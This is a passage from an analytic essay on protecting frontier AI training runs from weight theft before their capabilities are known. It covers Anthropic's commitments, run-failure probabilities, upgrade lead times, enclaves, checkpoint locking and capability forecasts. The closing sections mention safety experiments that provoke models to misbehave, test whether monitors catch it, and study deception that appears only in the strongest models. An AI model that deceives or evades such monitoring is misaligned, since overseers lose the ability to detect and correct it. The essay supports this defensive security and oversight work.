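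Amodei replied with a list of costly choices that Anthropic had made, including supporting SB 53 and delaying the release of Mythos. Zvi agreed that they were costly, but thought that circumstances had forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list is better evidence of the company's intentions than of its duties, since it could have chosen differently without breaking a promise.

Anthropic's main defense is that safety depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. This is a serious argument against promising to pause alone, but a less convincing reason not to promise SL4. Better security does not in itself stop a company from training models, and it keeps careless rivals from catching up by stealing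 the leader's weights, which would defeat the purpose of the leader's caution. The defense is stronger to the extent that SL4 slows research, as both RAND's specialists and OpenAI's experience suggest it might. By Amodei's account, leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay, but Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its competitors.

Anthropic also defends its less specific wording. It found fixed lists of controls for future capabilities too rigid, and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must address. This has an advantage for weight security, since a list written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated models that find thousands of unknown flaws. But someone has to judge the argument, and Anthropic requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly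 capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Those reviewers could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without judging whether a thief could reach run A.

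## Protecting a run before its capabilities are known

Most of the companies' commitments begin only when staff have some evidence of what a model can do. Until then, the developer of run A has to guess how much protection it needs, and that guess also has to cover the other nineteen runs.

### One baseline for twenty uncertain runs

Suppose staff think that each of the twenty runs has a 5 percent chance of producing a model that needs more protection than the organization baseline provides. For the average run the baseline looks adequate, since nineteen runs in twenty will never need more. But an attacker who takes over a shared system may reach all twenty, so the baseline has to suit the riskiest of them. If the runs are independent of one another, the chance that it falls short for somebody is high:

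chance that at least one run needs more = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

If the runs rise or fall together, so that either all twenty need more protection or none does, the chance is only 5 percent.

Real runs lie between these extremes. A developer's teams share much of their code, data and training methods, and runs of similar scale tend to reach similar abilities, so a shared improvement raises the abilities of many runs at once. But runs also differ in size, final stages of training and luck.

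Models that a company releases together give a rough idea of how similar its models' capabilities are. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day in July 2026, and they scored 161, 159 and 156. GPT-5 and its two smaller versions had scored 150, 146 and 141. If a dangerous ability appeared at 158, two of the three GPT-5.6 models would have it. The weakest of the three matched GPT-5.3 Codex, which had set the record only five months earlier, so a company's lesser models can soon be as capable as its recent best. Unrelated experiments probably vary more, since these are all released models and a company may train its smaller models on the outputs of the larger one.

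Suppose runs are partially linked because they share a recipe, and that recipe turns out unusually strong one time in ten. Each run then has a 32 percent chance of needing more protection if the recipe is unusually strong and a 2 percent chance otherwise, so the average is still 5 percent.

| How the runs relate | Chance that at least one needs more | Average number that do, when any does |
|---|---|---|
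| Independent | 64% | 1.6 |
| Partly linked, as in the example | 40% | 2.5 |
| All rise or fall together | 5% | 20 |

When runs are linked, a developer needs extra protection less often, but for more runs at once. With independent runs, the developer can expect to need one or two places in an enclave fairly often. In the partly linked example, if the common recipe turns out strong, about six of the twenty runs need more protection at the same time, and an enclave built for one run would be far too small.

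### Why waiting for the result is too late

The timing matters as much as the odds. Suppose training takes four months, evaluation takes one, and upgrading the protection takes six. Those six months are the upgrade's lead time, the time between deciding on a protection and having it in working order. The gap for any copy of the weights is then easy to calculate:

time under the lower protection = date the upgrade starts + lead time − date staff save the copy

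A result below zero means no gap. The table counts months from the start of training.

| When the upgrade starts | When it is ready | Gap for the final weights | Gap for a checkpoint from the end of month 3 | Gap for a checkpoint from the end of month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the evaluation result arrives (month 5) | Month 11 | 7 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| When training starts | Month 6 | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
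| Six months before training ends | Month 4 | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| Six months before training starts | Month 0 | None | None | None |

To protect the final weights as soon as training ends, the developer has to start the upgrade two months before training begins. There is no model to test at that point, so the developer can act only on a forecast or a standing rule. Protecting every checkpoint means deciding four months before that. Early checkpoints are less useful to a thief, but the one from the end of month 3 already contains three quarters of the training.

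Longer training helps only a developer that starts its security upgrade early. Epoch AI sees economic reasons against runs longer than about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent range from 2025 to 2029. If run A trained for nine months, an upgrade that began with it would be ready three months before the final weights existed. If the developer instead waited for the evaluation result, the final weights would still spend seven months under the lower protection, because the evaluation and upgrade take that long however long training lasts. The checkpoint from the end of month 1 would spend 15 months under that protection.

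Those seven months are also when the weights are most worth stealing. According to Epoch AI, the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag at six to seven months. If the developer releases run A's model in month 5, a thief might be able to download something comparable between months 9 and 12. An upgrade ready in month 11 would mostly protect the next model. These lags are averages, and a model with an unusual skill could stay ahead for much longer.

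If the chance of a new break-in is 1 percent a month, shortening the gap between the first valuable checkpoint and the security upgrade from seven months to two cuts the risk from 6.8 percent to 2 percent. But an intruder who already controls the storage service needs only enough time to copy the files, so the shorter gap may not help at all. To stop that intruder, the upgrade has to be ready before the first valuable checkpoint, and it has to remove the intruder as well as keep out new ones.

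### How far models move during an upgrade

While a developer builds protection for today's models, its researchers are improving them. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best models gain 7 points during a six-month security upgrade, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They gain 28 points in two years, a plausible construction time for secure buildings. The record has already risen by a similar amount over two years, from 137 in September 2024 to 166, Astra's score, in September 2026. Epoch AI has also published a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, which would give similar results.

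The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. One way to interpret them is to convert them into changes in time horizon, a measure used by METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of attempts. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of this horizon. If that still holds, a 7-point gain multiplies the horizon by 2.6. A developer whose best model can do one-hour tasks would then have one that can do tasks of about two and a half hours when a six-month upgrade is ready. A 28-point gain over two years multiplies the horizon by nearly 50, so the developer's best model could do tasks of about six working days.

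This growth can turn a small risk into a large one before the upgrade is finished. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a fixed score, and forecasts of a run's score have a typical error, or standard deviation, of 4 points. If a run has a 5 percent chance of reaching that score, the threshold is 6.6 points above its forecast. A comparable run six months later should score 7 points higher, which raises the chance to 54 percent. After a year it is 97 percent. If the standard deviation is 8 points and the starting chance is still 5 percent, the chance is 22 percent after six months and 54 percent after a year.

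A developer that thinks its security upgrade has only a 5 percent chance of being necessary may be judging the wrong run. The upgrade will mostly protect runs that start after it is finished, and those runs are much more likely to need it.

No dangerous ability corresponds to a single score on a general index, and a high score doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November 2026 on tasks from its own work met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Growth could also depart from the trend. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose models might then improve much faster.

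Some security measures take years to put in place, so companies need to choose them with future models in mind. The first version of the SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to plan, such as buildings, hardware purchases and trained organizations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about algorithmic insights. They say a company that may one day need their top two security levels should plan its facilities, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if it won't complete them for years.

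### Four policies for an unassessed run

A developer that accepts this reasoning still has several ways to act on it.

| Policy | What must exist beforehand | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the baseline for everyone | Stronger shared systems and vetted staff | Every run, including those nobody suspected | Cost pushes the chosen level below what the riskiest run needs |
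| Put uncertain runs in an enclave and release them after evaluation | A working enclave with spare chips, and rules for release | Uncertain runs from their first checkpoint | Staff leave a dangerous run outside, or release one after a faulty test |
| Stop and lock the weights at set checkpoints | Quick tests, offline storage, a record of every copy, and authority to halt a run | The weights from the moment staff lock them | A thief copies them before the lock, and nobody can use or study them after it |
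| Accept the gap | Alarms, and an executive who answers for the decision | The speed of research | A thief takes the weights, perhaps without anyone noticing |

#### Raising the baseline

If the developer upgraded protection for each run separately, an average of nineteen of the twenty upgrades would turn out to be unnecessary. One upgrade to the shared systems covers every run, and in the partly linked example there is a 40 percent chance that these twenty runs alone make it necessary.

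The case for protecting a run before its capabilities are known weakens as the security level rises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the measures at their two lowest levels to impose little burden, and think frontier developers can probably begin on the third today, regardless of which attackers they are worried about. They warn that the fourth and fifth are likely to reshape how a company operates. Their levels are for protecting insights, and they expect protecting weights to disrupt daily work less. Even so, a developer would find it much easier to protect all its runs at SL3 than at SL4.

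A company can also fall short of the security level it has chosen. It may approve an SL3 baseline and then upgrade its systems in stages, starting with the easiest. Until staff have converted every sign-on service and old program account, an attacker can use any that remain. The TanStack malware reached OpenAI this way in May 2026.

#### Enclave by default

Under this policy, Run A begins inside the enclave, and its team has to show that the model is harmless enough to leave. The policy doesn't require anyone to recognize the danger in advance, but someone still has to decide which runs are uncertain.

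The number of places depends on how many uncertain runs start and how long they stay:

runs inside on average = uncertain runs started per month × months each one stays

If the developer starts one uncertain run a month, and each stays in the enclave for four months of training and one of evaluation, the enclave holds five runs at a time. If evaluation takes three months, it holds seven. A developer that classifies three runs a month as uncertain needs room for fifteen, even with one month of evaluation, which comes close to raising everyone's baseline security to the enclave's level.

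Release is the weak point because tests can miss dangerous models. If they catch 80 percent, each run still has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous model that is released. Across twenty independent runs, the chance of at least one such release is 18 percent, much lower than the 64 percent without tests but still considerable. Researchers may also find new abilities in a released model months later, through further training or better tools. By then it may have spread to many machines, and recalling it would mean finding every copy. The developer should therefore release a model only if it falls well short of the threshold.

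The largest training run may not fit in an enclave. Epoch AI notes that as training approaches nine months, developers could keep adding computing power by spreading a run across more clusters. That conflicts with the SL5 draft's limit of one facility per enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that separate sites could use reinforcement learning and exchange updates once a day on physical media. If nobody makes that work, the enclave will suit mid-sized runs better than the largest one, which may well be the riskiest.

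#### Stopping and locking

A developer can pause training at preset points and test the latest checkpoint. If the result is worrying, staff encrypt that checkpoint, move it to offline storage, split the key among several people and delete every working copy. Training resumes only when stronger protection is ready.

Pausing run A for a week of tests after each of its first three months would make it about three weeks longer, though its chips could do other work during the pauses. A dangerous ability could then go unnoticed for about five weeks, which is a month of training plus a week of tests. Detection could take longer, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run has usually not had the final training that brings out a model's skills. Staff could allow for this by locking the weights at a lower test score than the one they consider dangerous.

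Storage for one checkpoint is far cheaper than an enclave, and a developer could probably set it up in weeks. But it adds the risk of losing the key. RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any alternative way of recovering a lost key, because a thief could use it too. Under that rule, a company that lost the key would lose the run and everything it had spent on it.

The delay may be an even bigger drawback, because the best models elsewhere would gain about 7 points during a six-month lock, and run A's model might fall behind them. Management would be under pressure to unlock it early, and the policy works only if whoever can halt the run can resist that pressure.

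#### Accepting the gap

Accepting the gap can be reasonable when the model is unlikely to be dangerous and comparable weights will soon be free to download, because a strict enclave would then have little benefit. If the chance of a break-in is 1 percent per month, as assumed earlier, a run with a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous model and a seven-month gap has a 0.34 percent chance of ending in the theft of a dangerous model.

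An executive who approved twenty runs one at a time would see that small figure twenty times, but one intruder in the shared systems could take the weights of all twenty. If the runs are independent, the chance of a break-in that exposes at least one dangerous model is 6.8 percent × 64 percent, or 4.4 percent, about thirteen times the figure for a single run. Someone responsible for the whole company should therefore make the decision. The approval should also have an expiry date, because an acceptable risk may grow tenfold in six months.

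Because the four policies need different amounts of preparation, a developer can combine them. It could set up the locked storage within weeks, then raise the baseline to SL3 over the following months while building the enclave. Until the enclave is ready, locking is the only one of the four that can give an unexpectedly dangerous model protection above SL3.

### Safety research needs access too

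Enclaves slow research, and they may slow safety research most. Much of that work involves experimenting on the newest model, such as by provoking it to misbehave, checking whether a monitoring system detects the misbehavior, or seeing how further training changes the model. Researchers have no general theory that could replace these experiments. In an enclave, they wait for approvals, can discuss results with fewer colleagues, and may not be able to use the newest model as an assistant in their other work.

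Suppose each experiment takes a day and depends on the result of the one before. A researcher can run 20 experiments in a month with 20 working days, but only 10 if each also needs a day for approval. An evaluation that needs 20 experiments would then take two months instead of one, and every run whose capabilities are still unknown would stay in the enclave longer.

How much a restriction hurts depends on the kind of research. Testing a model's behavior mostly requires text, which a tight limit on outgoing data barely affects. Interpretability research may need the numbers the model computes internally. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a complete record takes 2 MB per token. At a cap of 1 MB per second, the record for a 1,000-token document would take 33 minutes to leave the enclave, while the text alone would take a few thousandths of a second.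 RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought legitimate users would hardly notice them, while others expected severe harm. Both groups could be right about different users. Putting the analysis tools inside the enclave would solve the problem for interpretability, because only the findings would have to leave.

Researchers could also develop their methods on a weaker model outside the enclave and use the enclave only to confirm them. The GPT-5.6 scores are close enough to suggest that a smaller version can be a reasonable substitute for many purposes, but it is a poor one for studying an ability or a form of deception that appears only in the strongest model. Releasing harmless models also helps only partly, because the one run in twenty that stays inside in the example is the one safety researchers most need to study.

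The developer can instead admit more safety researchers to the enclave and accept some extra risk. If 30 of them join run A's team of 15, the yearly chance that at least one person with access is compromised rises from 1.5 to 4.4 percent, at the earlier rate of 1 in 1,000 per person. On the ordinary cluster, where 400 people could change the code around run A, that chance was 33 percent. The objection is a good reason to design the enclave around safety work from the start and to give that work priority for approvals, but a weaker reason to leave the model outside. It is strongest against locking, which stops all safety research on the model.

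### Whether forecasts are good enough

If developers could predict which runs will be dangerous, they could protect those early and leave the rest alone. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index gives some reason to think they could. Benchmark scores in Epoch AI's data are also well correlated, even across fields, so a forecast of general capability is partly informative about each particular skill.

But the trend has already changed once. According to Epoch AI, the best models without extended reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and the pace rose to 14 after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A forecast made that month from the old rate would have predicted a gain of 12 points in two years, but the record rose by about 29. Developers try out new methods like this in experimental runs, so forecasts are most likely to be wrong for those runs, which is also where developers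 most need them.

Forecasts of particular skills are even less reliable. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that Astra had the highest overall score, 166. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Epoch AI also warns that a specialized model can receive a low score even if it is very capable in its field. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could therefore look harmless in a forecast of general capability.

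Forecasts are more useful for ranking runs. Suppose they give two runs a 40 percent chance each of needing more protection and eighteen others a 1 percent chance each. The first two belong in the enclave. But there is about a 17 percent chance that at least one of the other eighteen needs more protection, so even good forecasts would not remove the case for a stronger baseline.

### Protection for runs that did not need it

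A higher baseline is useful even though most of the runs it covers are harmless. Their weights are worth money, their code often contains the same methods as the riskiest run, and some of the models will become more capable through later training. A baseline that cannot stop a state may still keep out criminal groups, which would reduce the number of people who could end up with a dangerous model.

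These benefits do not justify every measure. A team that trains a small translation model gains almost nothing from shielded rooms or a ban on remote work, and its members may leave if they have to accept them. The developer does better to move the sensitive runs elsewhere than to impose such measures on the harmless ones. Spending on cheaper measures isn't necessarily wasted when this year's runs turn out to be harmless, because next year's runs will use the same sign-on service and build system. It would be wasted only if no later run needed the protection before the equipment became obsolete, and at 14 points a year a developer has little reason to expect that.
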